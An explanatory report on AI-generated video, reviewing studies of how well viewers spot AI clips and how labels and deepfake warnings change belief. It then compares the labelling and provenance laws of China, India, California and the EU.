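Platforms leave many AI videos unlabelled, and labels only help if they change what viewers think. The better viewers recognise AI video on their own, the less they need labels. In recent online tests, people answered correctly a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Recognising AI video without a label

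*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these tests, had 973 American adults each watch 18 silent clips of everyday scenes. Half the clips came from Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, and half were recordings of similar subjects. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) showed 36 silent clips to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested an estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, on muted clips of one person speaking. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) played every clip twice to 40 people in a laboratory.

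| Experiment | Video models | Clip length | AI clips recognised | Real clips recognised | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | Sora 2, Veo 3, Midjourney | Short, on a loop | 61.5% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Veo 3, LTX Video, Wan VACE | 8–12 seconds | 57% | 64% | 60% |
| Shykula and colleagues | Seven models from July 2025 to March 2026 | 5 seconds | 52.6% | 76.0% | 64% |
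| Shi and colleagues | Veo 3.1 | 5 seconds, twice | – | – | 78.4% |

Participants in a study by Shykula and colleagues called 52.6% of the generated clips fake, but only 24% of the real ones. People who were guessing would have called both kinds fake equally often, so the paper's subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", is too pessimistic. Shykula and colleagues chose it because recognising 52.6% of the fakes looks like guesswork.

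The subtitle is accurate for LTX 2.3, though, an open model from Lightricks. Participants recognised 25.2% of the clips it made from a still image, almost the same as the rate at which they mistook real footage for AI video. They recognised 47.5% of Veo 3.1's clips, 58.5% of Kling 3.0's and 76.5% of Grok Imagine's. Each figure comes from only about 100 to 130 answers, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

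Such results go out of date quickly. In the test by Sarfraz and colleagues, participants recognised 79% of the image-to-video clips, which an earlier Lightricks model had made. The two tests showed different subjects, so the newer model may not account for all of the difference. Older kinds of fake are also easier to spot. The people who caught 52.6% of the new clips caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other collections, made largely by swapping or animating faces.

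Sarfraz and colleagues found that when a model had widened a real shot by generating scenery around it, participants recognised the clip as AI 49% of the time, and only 32% in historical scenes. The editing program DaVinci Resolve has a similar feature, AI Set Extender.

The higher score in the laboratory is probably partly due to the set-up. Shi and colleagues used clips of physical events, in which a model's mistakes can be obvious on a second look. In one clip, a dispenser pours juice but the level of the liquid never changes. People mostly watched the stream on the first viewing and looked more at the level on the second.

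#### Suspicion of real footage

Participants also mistook many real recordings for AI, 24% in the test by Shykula and colleagues and about 36% in the two other online tests. They did worst on real landscapes. Sarfraz and colleagues found that people identified these correctly only about 48% of the time, and concluded that viewers lean towards assuming AI. Their figures don't support that as a general rule, since participants answered "AI" for about 46% of all clips, half of which were AI. Xue and colleagues found no significant lean either way. People seem to make both mistakes often, taking AI video for real and real video for AI, and any lean towards assuming AI may be limited to scenery.

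Viewers are also poor judges of their own skill. In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, the least accurate quarter of participants predicted they would get 59% right but got 45%, while the most accurate quarter predicted 64% but got 82%. People who were too sure of an answer were more willing to share a video they believed was real and less willing to share one they believed was AI. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the people who most need a label may not look for one.

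### Warnings before a deepfake

People can know that a video is fake and still rely on it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, participants watched a minute of apparently secret footage in which a fictional local official, John Carter, admitted taking a bribe. Some first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". A control group saw a version in which slot machine noise covered the confession. Everyone then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) through 0 ("impossible to say") to +3 (definitely guilty).

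The table gives the results of the second experiment, which also tested a general reminder that deepfakes exist.

| Video and warning | Average guilt rating | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general reminder | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| Real video, general reminder | 1.49 | 82.1% |
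| Real video, false specific warning | 1.29 | 65.8% |
| Confession covered by noise | −0.29 | 10.4% |

The specific warning reduced the deepfake's effect on the guilt rating by a little over 60%, measured against the control group. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the remaining effect. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the warning and the deepfake agreed that the video was fake, but 28 of those 52 still used it to conclude that Carter was guilty.

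The third experiment used a fully AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing that someone had seen her eating meat. The warning cut the share of viewers who believed the confession because of the video, from 87.5% to 56.0%.

The main weakness is that Carter is fictional. Participants had no other facts to rely on, and some may have treated the confession as part of a story, as they would when watching a film. Clark and Lewandowsky accept they cannot rule this out. The sensible answer for somebody who discounts the video is "impossible to say", but people may dislike giving it when an experimenter asks for a verdict.

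Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, including Clark and Lewandowsky, repeated the basic result in two experiments with 1,250 British participants each (*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, 2026). A deepfake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. Participants warned that the content was "likely to be false" still gave higher guilt ratings than those who had seen no video. A warning combined with a voiceover about the witness's fraud convictions only halved the effect. The larger samples make chance an unlikely explanation, but the politician was again fictional.

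*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) gives a second-hand account of a study in which fact-checks did not undo all the damage to the targeted candidates.

### The wording of a label

The word "deepfake" suggests deception, and platforms usually choose a milder label, such as "AI-generated". The best test of that wording used still images. In two experiments in late 2023, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans one social media post each (*Labeling AI-generated media online*, 2025). Every post contained an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had called misleading.

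In the first experiment, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a typical participant from the middle of the unlabelled group to its 44th percentile. The "Manipulated" label lowered belief by 0.27, or to about the 39th percentile. In the second experiment, a label stating that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

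The "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. In the first experiment, the labels "manipulated" and "false" did make people less willing to share it. A platform that mainly wants to slow the spread of a fake, rather than just tell viewers its origin, would therefore have reason to choose a blunter label.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found no such difference in April 2025. They showed 877 German Instagram users a mix of real and AI images. The labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" reduced belief in the labelled images by almost the same amount, about 0.27 standard deviations. But the smaller text under "Misleading" also said that AI had generated the media, so the two labels overlapped.

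Labels on written arguments seem to have less effect. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) covers messages about four policy questions, including drug imports and college athletes' pay. The result may not apply to footage of a riot, which persuades people because they think the riot took place, while an argument for importing cheaper drugs can be sound whoever wrote it. It may still apply to a synthetic presenter reading a script, because viewers respond mainly to the words.

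### Side effects on other videos

#### Unlabelled fakes may seem more real

If viewers learn that a platform labels AI content, they may take a missing label as a sign that a video is real. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this by labelling only three of the six AI images each participant saw. On a scale from 0 to 1, people who had seen labels rated the unlabelled images about 0.02 more authentic than the control group did. Labelling an image lowered its rating by about 0.09.

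An increase of 0.02 is small, and most of it may be harmless, because ratings rose by 0.024 for genuine photographs and by only 0.011 for unlabelled AI images. The smaller rise could easily be chance, and the experiment was too small to establish whether the two kinds of image differed. The worrying possibility that labels make people more likely to believe AI images that were not labelled therefore remains unproven. Pawelczyk and colleagues reasonably argue that even a slight increase could matter on a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

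#### Genuine videos may seem fake

In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) studied 100 people in two groups. One group first watched AI videos that were clearly disclosed as AI, while the other watched videos made by people. Both groups then watched more videos made by people. The group that had seen AI videos reported more doubt that these were authentic and less confidence in its own judgments.

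The two results are compatible because the studies varied different things. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed all their groups the same images and changed only the labels, so they measured the labels' effect. Wolf and colleagues changed the videos, and realistic AI footage might have made people suspicious with or without a disclosure.

Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments provide more direct evidence that a warning can discredit a real recording. The general reminder did not make participants more likely to call the real Carter video a deepfake, but it lowered their ratings of his guilt. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general reminders. A false warning about the video itself cut the share of participants who relied on the genuine confession from 89.7% to 65.8%. But a false warning made no significant difference with the vegan influencer.

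A politician caught on camera could exploit this by calling the recording a deepfake, a tactic known as the "liar's dividend". The experiments don't measure how well that would work, because the warning appeared to come from the platform, not the person accused.

### How a video was made and whether it misleads

An AI label describes how a video was made, but many viewers also take it as a comment on whether the video is true. In one experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, participants rated the label "AI-generated" as more helpful for judging a post's truth than a warning that the image could mislead people. Every post in that study was misleading, so participants who inferred this from the AI label happened to be right.

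AI labels can make people doubt true information. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labeling a headline as AI-generated lowered its perceived accuracy whether it was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* raises the same concern about true information that appears with AI images.

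The first of two example films is a guide to a ferry trip through a Norwegian fjord. Fog kept the drone on the ground, so the filmmaker generated a ten-second aerial view that closely matches the real fjord. The route, prices and sailing times are correct.

The second is an interview with a council leader. The reporter asks whether she has met a property developer, and she says yes, then whether she took his money, and she says no. The editor places her "yes" after the question about money. A camera recorded every frame and word, but viewers will think she confessed to taking a bribe.

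An accurate AI label goes on the travel film but not on the interview. Viewers who read the label as a warning will doubt the travel film's sailing times and trust the interview's false confession. Changing the label to "edited" would not help, because it would apply to both films and to nearly everything else people watch. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* argues that labels should indicate whether a change matters to the audience, but no single badge can do that for both films and also show which of them used AI.

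Platforms could use one notice to disclose that an interview was edited with AI and another to warn that the edit is misleading. Software can often add the first by reading a watermark or Content Credentials. The second requires somebody to find the full interview, compare it with the cut and make a judgment that the editor may dispute, which platforms can do for only a small number of prominent videos. They therefore have a strong incentive to label the use of AI and let viewers judge whether a video is true, but the experiments suggest that viewers often judge wrongly.

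### Scrolling through a feed

In all the recognition tests, participants were asked to look for AI. People scrolling through Shorts usually aren't looking for it, so the share of fakes they notice could be well below 60%. But a feed also has sound, captions, account names and comments from suspicious viewers, which could help. Apart from clips with widened scenery or with swapped or animated faces, the test clips were either wholly real or wholly AI, so no participant had to spot two generated seconds in a documentary, for example.

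The experiments on warnings probably overstate what ordinary labels do. Spearing and colleagues showed their warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds before the video. Wittenberg and colleagues put a small banner below the image, and some participants said they had missed it at first, even with only one post to look at. Viewers could more easily overlook a small symbol, such as the EU's common icon, when the next video is already loading. They might also stop noticing labels they see dozens of times a day, but no experiment here followed people for long enough to find out. Participants' answers about what they would share are also only a rough guide to what they actually share.

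Comments on the Sora app offer some evidence from ordinary viewing. Every video on the app was AI-generated, and its users knew this. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) quotes one who wrote, "Forgot this was AI for a second." Another wondered how the people in a house would react, then remembered that they did not exist. Such comments can't show how common these lapses are, but they suggest that viewers can know a video is AI-generated and still forget it while watching.

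A platform could settle much of this by showing different labels to randomly chosen groups of users and comparing what they watch, share and report. Where the law requires a label, the platform could vary its wording, size or position so that every user still sees one.

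## Laws that bind both tools and platforms in China, India and California

People often generate a clip with one company's tool and post it on another's platform, so a mark added by the tool achieves little if the platform strips or ignores it. China, India and California have each put duties on both tools and platforms. China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and India's on 20 February 2026. California's first rules took effect on 2 August 2026, and more follow in 2027 and 2028.

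### China

AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) is an English translation of the Chinese rules, which require both a visible ("explicit") label and an "implicit" label in the file's data.

China's labelling measures require a company that generates video for users to put a conspicuous notice on the opening frames and around the player. If users can download or export the video, the file must also contain a visible label. The company must record in the file's metadata that the content is synthetic, along with the company's name or code and a reference number. The measures encourage but do not require invisible watermarks. A mandatory national standard sets details such as the size of the visible label and how to write the metadata in each file format, according to ocpl's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*.

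The visible label applies only to types of service listed in an earlier regulation on "deep synthesis". However, the measures have no exception for small edits, so two generated seconds at the end of a recorded shot could need marking.

The platform that publishes the video must check its metadata and then tell viewers one of three things:

- The video **is** synthetic, if the metadata identifies it as synthetic.
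- The video **may be** synthetic, if the metadata is missing but the uploader has declared AI use.
- The video is **suspected** of being synthetic, if there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform notices a visible label or other traces of AI.

In each case, the platform adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata. Oddly, an uploader's own admission produces only a "may be", but the three notices show viewers how strong the evidence is, which YouTube's single label does not. jeffxiong's *The Label Mandate* describes a small, semi-transparent line in the lower left corner of videos on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app.

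#### Exporting a clean copy

Editors working on an advert or a film will not want a visible label burnt into a generated shot. Article 9 lets the company supply a file without one if the user asks. The service agreement must first make clear that the user is then responsible for labelling, and the company must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. Article 9 does not provide for leaving out the metadata, so a platform should still be able to identify the clip.

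Users must declare synthetic content when they publish it. Nobody may "maliciously" delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. An editor who loses the metadata by converting a file to another format has probably not broken that rule, but must still declare the clip.

#### Enforcement

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), announced warnings, correction orders and app-store removals within three months, on 25 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals*.

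TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the regulators announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items. The offences included inventing incidents and impersonating public figures, so these totals do not show how many accounts were penalized only for omitting a label.

Reuters reports that on 28 April the CAC ordered ByteDance's Jianying (the Chinese sister app of CapCut), Jimeng (a video generator) and Maoxiang to comply with the labelling rules. The regulator said the three apps had not effectively carried out the required labelling. It summoned, warned and penalised those responsible but gave no details, so the exact failure and the size of any fine are unknown. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) calls two of the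 services CapCut and Dreamina, the names of the international versions, but Reuters' names fit a Chinese order better.

In Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, a CAC official surnamed Yu says that major platforms have complied quickly and that labelling has grown rapidly. However, the April order shows that Jianying, one of the best-known editing apps in China, was still falling short almost eight months after the rules began.

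### India

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) amended its internet rules on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. They apply to "intermediaries", which Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* describes as anyone who receives, stores or sends material on another person's behalf. An editing service that generates clips in the cloud and stores them for its users fits that description fairly well, but a program that runs entirely on the user's computer fits less easily.

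#### What counts as synthetic

India's rules cover sound, pictures and video created or altered with a computer so that they seem real. ThePrint quotes the ministry's explanation that the result must also be "likely to be indistinguishable from a real person or real-world event". An obvious cartoon therefore falls outside the definition, although China's measures would cover it.

India's rules exempt routine editing in good faith, but only if the edit does not materially change or misrepresent the substance, context or meaning of the original. The ministry's examples include colour adjustment, noise reduction, compression and transcription, and India TV's *Good faith AI use exempt as India tightens synthetic content rules* (2026) adds stabilising footage.

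This test depends on the effect on the viewer, not on the tool. Holding a shot of a fish market for two more seconds would probably pass, but using the same feature to make an interviewee appear to hesitate after a difficult question might not. The ministry also exempts training materials made in good faith, so the garden centre's forklift video would probably need no label in India, even though its accidents are invented.

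#### Labels and declarations

Synthetic video that is otherwise lawful needs a prominent label and, where technically possible, permanent metadata or a unique identifier. Chambers' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* explains that services must not let anyone remove either. Large social media platforms must also ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label synthetic content.

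India's October 2025 draft rules would have required the label to cover 10% of the picture. *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) notes that the final rules require only that the label be prominent. In April the ministry proposed a stricter rule that would keep the label visible for the whole video. ThePrint reports that it extended the deadline for comments to 7 May. IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026) reports that a minister mentioned clear labelling when he summarised the rules for parliament on 6 August. The article does not mention a continuous label, so the proposal may still be pending.

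#### Removal deadlines

The February amendments also shortened the deadlines for dealing with unlawful material. The first three rows below come from a copy of the ministry's FAQ (MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*), and the last comes from Singh.

| What the platform receives | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| A court or government order to remove content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
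| Certain other requests for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| A general complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The three-hour limit covers unlawful content of any kind, including genuine recordings. A missing AI label does not by itself trigger the limit. A platform that breaks the rules may lose its "safe harbour", its usual legal protection from liability for what its users post.

### California

California's AI Transparency Act has changed twice since the state passed it in 2024. California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) set a start date of 1 January 2026, but an amendment in October 2025 moved it to 2 August 2026. The headline of California Senate's press release, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), gives a date one day too early.

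Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000 less than two months after the Act took effect. The new law rewrote much of the Act with immediate effect on 30 September, so earlier guides are unreliable, particularly on which companies the Act covers and on visible labels.

#### The generating tool

The Act used to cover generators with more than a million monthly users. According to the text published by CalMatters (2026), it now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that the public can use in California. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) says SB 1000 also ended an exemption for certain film, television and streaming services but kept one for video games.

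The company must put a hidden disclosure in any picture, video or sound that its system creates or alters, as far as this is technically feasible. It has to give:

- the company's name
- the name and version of the AI system
- the date and time
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created or altered the content

The disclosure must follow widely recognised standards and be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove". Adobe's automatic export data contains nearly the same fields, which fits the company's explanation that new transparency laws prompted the change. Content Credentials alone would be unlikely to meet the permanence requirement, because many programs discard them. A company would probably also need an invisible watermark, unless a regulator accepted that nothing stronger was feasible.

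California requires no disclosure for "minor modifications", which it defines with a fixed list: changes to brightness, contrast or colour, sharpening, saturating, resizing, scaling, cropping, converting the file format, and removing noise. The EU uses the looser phrase "standard editing". Generative Extend is not on California's list, so Adobe must mark even the two harmless seconds added to the fish market clip. The list is easy to apply, but a company could argue that "scaling" covers an AI upscaler that invents pores and eyelashes, which is a larger invention than those two seconds.

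Companies must also offer a free public tool that lets users upload a file or paste a link to check whether the company's own system made or altered it. *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported a shortage of such tools 16 days after the Act took effect, and Indicator and WITNESS found similar gaps that month. SB 1000 lets a company send users to someone else's compatible tool, which should help small developers.

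The Act no longer requires any visible label. It originally required companies to offer users the option of one, but SB 1000 removed that requirement.

#### Platforms and cameras

From 1 January 2027, the Act will also bind social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and search engines with more than 2 million monthly users. They will have to check the content they distribute for standard provenance data and tell users when that data reliably indicates that the content came from an AI system or a camera. The notice must be clear and conspicuous and name the AI system or device. Users must also be able to inspect the full data.

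Platforms must not knowingly strip such data if they can feasibly keep it. In the Washington Post's 2025 test, all eight platforms removed it. Platforms could argue that compressing a video unavoidably breaks the old signature, but TikTok already writes new C2PA data about its own labels, so a replacement is possible.

From the same day, websites that offer AI models for download also must not knowingly supply a system that leaves out the required disclosures. This could affect open video models such as Tencent's, although it would not remove copies that people already have.

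From 1 January 2028, new cameras and phones must record the maker, model and time by default, where feasible, and let users choose whether to include the data. The rule covers only devices first produced for sale from that date, so most genuine footage will probably still lack this data for years.

Each violation costs $5,000, and each day counts separately. One continuing violation would cost $150,000 after 30 days.

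### One clip under all three laws

Suppose a user of one company's editing app generates a realistic ten-second clip of floodwater pouring into a metro station. The user exports the clip as an MP4 and posts it on another company's large video platform.

| Step | China | India | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app generates the clip | Visible label and metadata | Prominent label, and permanent metadata or an identifier where possible | Hidden disclosure only |
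| The user exports it | Visible label stays, unless the user asks for a clean copy under Article 9 | The app must not let the user remove the label or metadata | Hidden disclosure stays, and a free tool can read it |
| The user posts it | Must declare it | Must declare it on a large platform | No duty under the Act |
| The platform shows it | Checks metadata and marks the clip as confirmed, possible or suspected AI | Checks the declaration and adds a label | From 2027, shows standard provenance data and keeps it where feasible |
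| A court or the government orders its removal as unlawful | Outside the labelling measures | Three hours to comply | Outside the Act |

Honest users cause few problems. Viewers of their clips in China and India should see a label now, but viewers in California may not see one until January unless the platform labels the clip voluntarily.

Suppose instead that the user first shrinks the file in an old program that drops the metadata, then forgets to declare the clip. A Chinese platform might still notice the visible label in the picture. In California, the platform would find no standard data to display, and the Act does not require it to run a detector. A watermark might survive, but the platform may be unable to read one made by another company.

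If the user also crops out the label and falsely says the clip isn't AI-generated, only India clearly requires the platform to check that claim. A Chinese official told Geopolitechs that detecting AI content is not mandatory in China. India's approach is the strictest as written, but it depends on error-prone detectors. A platform that could lose its legal protection has an incentive to label doubtful clips as synthetic, including real ones.

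These laws are harder to apply when an editing app uses another company's model. If someone generates a video with Kling inside Premiere, for example, Adobe supplied the editor and Kuaishou produced the model. California puts the main duty on the AI system's producer, which must also tell licensees what their obligations are. If the producer knows that a licensee has altered the system so that it no longer complies, the producer has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it.

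### Objections

#### Cost

Small companies have the strongest complaint about cost. Singh reports concern that smaller Indian platforms will struggle to pay for moderation, detection and permanent identifiers. California's decision to drop the million-user threshold also extends its law to developers with very little money.

According to Yu, China's rules were designed around what platforms could afford. They require a hidden label stored as metadata instead of a complex watermark, and the label has to name only the latest platform that carried the file. This keeps the system cheap but makes the label easy to lose.

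In California, the trade group TechNet objected that SB 1000 would require AI developers to police their business customers, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), a June analysis of the bill. The bill partly addresses this objection by stating that developers need not monitor what licensees do, but it does not include the general exemption for business customers that TechNet wanted.

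#### Privacy

A record of how someone made a file could also help identify them. This matters most to people who post satire or evidence of abuse under a government that might punish them. China's reference numbers and six months of logs could make a clip easier to trace to an account, and India's government describes its metadata as "traceable". The minister's reason was that users should be able to identify synthetic material and avoid deception, but an "AI" label would achieve that without an identifier for each file.

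California's Act goes further to limit the privacy risk. Checking tools may not reveal personal information unless the person has expressly agreed, after a warning that nobody can recall copies already in circulation. Companies may not keep personal information from the tools beyond what the Act strictly requires.

Some people who cannot speak use AI voices, and Disability Rights California warned that marking this speech could misrepresent their own words as synthetic and reveal a disability. The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, worried that dishonest companies would exploit a permanent exemption. The final Act exempts assistive technology until 2029. After that, the hidden disclosure must state whether a system is mainly assistive, which could still reveal a user's disability.

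#### Speech

India's removal deadlines have drawn the sharpest criticism. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, says they turn platforms into "rapid fire censors", in a statement carried by NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights* (2026). A platform must act within three hours of receiving an order, even at night, and it risks far more by refusing than by deleting lawful content.

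Officials reply that 36 hours was too long once content had gone viral. That argument is convincing for intimate images, where every hour adds to the harm and the violation is usually obvious. It is much weaker for political parody, because a reviewer has to understand the context before deciding whether the parody is unlawful. A longer limit for political material would address much of the objection.

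Two petitioners challenged the removal system in the Bombay High Court on 4 February, six days before the amendment. Particle.news' *Kunal Kamra, Haresh Jagtiani Move Bombay High Court to Halt Sahyog Portal* summarises their argument that the system avoids legal safeguards such as notice and a hearing. Their case concerned the earlier 36-hour limit, not the labelling rules.

In California, the argument was over visible labels. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy opposed dropping them, arguing that they are the easiest way for consumers to learn where content came from. Becker answered that visible labels make unlabelled content look authentic and labelled content look suspect, whether or not either is true. Experiments on viewers support his claim about labelled content more strongly than his claim about unlabelled content.

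The change probably does little to help people who want to deceive, since they would never have chosen an optional label. Honest users can still type a caption. Starting in January, much will depend for ordinary viewers on how prominently platforms display the hidden data.

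## The EU's Article 50 and the exception for standard editing

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides disclosure duties between two parties. The provider, which supplies an AI system, must put a machine-readable mark in what the system generates. The deployer, which uses the system professionally, must tell viewers about deepfakes. Article 50 does not require platforms that only distribute other people's videos to read the marks or show a label, so on this point it is weaker than the Chinese and Indian rules.

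Article 50 also has an exception for "standard editing", which matters a great deal for programs that can both correct colour and generate a harbour that wasn't in the footage. The main guide to the exception is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

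### Providers and deployers

A company that offers a generative program in the EU under its own name is a provider, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges. Adobe would therefore probably be the provider of Premiere's video generator even when the user picks Kling. Adobe may rely on a mark that Kling's developer adds, but it remains responsible if that mark does not meet the requirements.

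Article 50 covers AI systems, not the models inside them, so Tencent apparently takes on no marking duty just by publishing its model weights. A company that builds an editing app on those weights does have the duty, even if the app is free and open source.

The producers of the fishing-town documentary would be the deployer, and their employees would not count as separate deployers. Somebody who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons has no duty to label it, even if they post it on social media. Regular income makes the activity professional, so a YouTuber who lives on advertising would have to label a deepfake.

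The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission interprets "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so content showing an invented but realistic person can be a deepfake, but content showing an elephant driving a car cannot. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer did not intend to deceive anyone. The disclosure must be visible or audible without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough.

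Works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional get lighter treatment. Their makers must still disclose a deepfake, but in a way that does not spoil the work. A feature film with a digital replica of a dead actor qualifies, while news reporting does not and documentaries are judged case by case. The Commission wants the ordinary labelling rules to apply to works that are both informative and creative.

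### Dates and penalties

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, points out that the delay did not cover the labelling of deepfakes.

Adobe had an extra four months to meet the marking duty for Generative Extend because it released the tool in 2025, while systems that first reached the market after 2 August had no extra time. The same duty has applied to both since 2 December.

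Neither duty applies to video generated before 2 August. If the documentary's producers generated their harbour shot in July, they could broadcast it in December without a label. The rule for AI-written text on matters of public interest is stricter because it depends on when the text is published.

Breaking Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000.

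### The ban on non-consensual intimate imagery

A separate ban took effect on 2 December. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, which prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher for large companies.

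The ban can apply to makers of editing software even though few of them intend their products to undress people in images. It covers a system when such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A program that can replace a person's jacket on request can probably also remove their clothes unless its maker prevents that. Under the regulation's recitals, safeguards can include filters on prompts and results, refusal training and ways to report misuse, and providers should correct the failures that people report.

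A professional user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Producing it by accident does not break the ban, nor does doing lawful work in a program with poor safeguards. The ban allows ordinary editing of existing intimate footage, such as changing the background or the contrast, provided the edit does not expose more of the body or change the sexual activity shown. A private individual who makes such an image falls outside the Act's definition of a deployer, but may well be committing a crime under national law.

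### The Code of Practice

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible, but does not name a technique. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts and published by the European Commission on 10 June, provides the detail. Companies may sign it or comply with Article 50 in some other way.

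#### Marks and detection tools

Signatories that provide video generators commit to at least two layers of marking, because no single technique yet meets all four requirements. One is digitally signed metadata recording that AI generated or manipulated the content. The other is an invisible watermark that should survive compression, cropping and screenshots. A company may use a single technique if it can prove the result is at least as good.

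Adobe's automatic C2PA data would satisfy the metadata layer. Rijsbosch and colleagues detected no watermark in their Adobe test file in September, although Adobe may use one that outsiders cannot read. If Adobe does not use a watermark, it would need to show that C2PA data alone is robust enough, which would be difficult because ordinary uploads often remove that data.

Each signatory must also offer a free way to detect its own marks, though services with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who submit very large numbers of files. The result must show whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or some other method. It may also show which parts of a video were changed by AI, which would be more useful to a doubtful viewer of the documentary than a simple "yes".

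CEPIC, a picture industry association, notes that a checker currently has to test each company's system in turn. The Code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to connect these systems. Signatories could use a standard way to pass queries between detectors, a public signal in the video that names the right detector, or a shared tool.

#### The common icon

Deployers can use a free EU icon built around the letters "AI". One version adds "generated" for wholly synthetic content, and another adds "modified" for partly synthetic content. In user tests across several member states, people noticed and understood the icon better when it included one of these words.

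The label should appear at the start of a video and, where possible, at regular intervals. If only one passage is a deepfake, the Code encourages the deployer to show the label during that passage. For the documentary, that could mean showing "AI generated" over the harbour for five seconds. Viewers would learn much more from that than from a notice about the whole film.

The label must be on the picture or appear to be, and viewers should not have to click anything to see it. A line in an expanded description would not meet these requirements. YouTube puts its label for long videos below the player, so a company following the Code may need to add its own.

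For evidently artistic works, the label can go next to the player, in the opening credits or on a cinema's ticket page. Internal training videos also get some flexibility, so the garden centre could announce before its forklift video starts that the presenter and the accidents are AI-generated. A realistic avatar of a manager would need disclosure too, since the Commission's examples of deepfakes include a synthetic chief executive congratulating staff.

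#### Who signed

The European Commission's list had 266 signatories on 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. According to the Commission, an organisation can sign one section without the other but cannot choose individual commitments within a section.

| Company | Product in editing or video | Signed the section for providers |
|---|---|---|
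| Google | Vids, YouTube's tools, Veo and Gemini Omni | Yes |
| Microsoft | Clipchamp | Yes |
| OpenAI | Sora models | Yes |
| Synthesia | Synthetic presenters | Yes |
| Adobe | Premiere, Firefly | Not listed |
| ByteDance | CapCut, Seedance | Not listed |
| Canva | Canva | Not listed |
| Blackmagic Design | DaVinci Resolve | Not listed |
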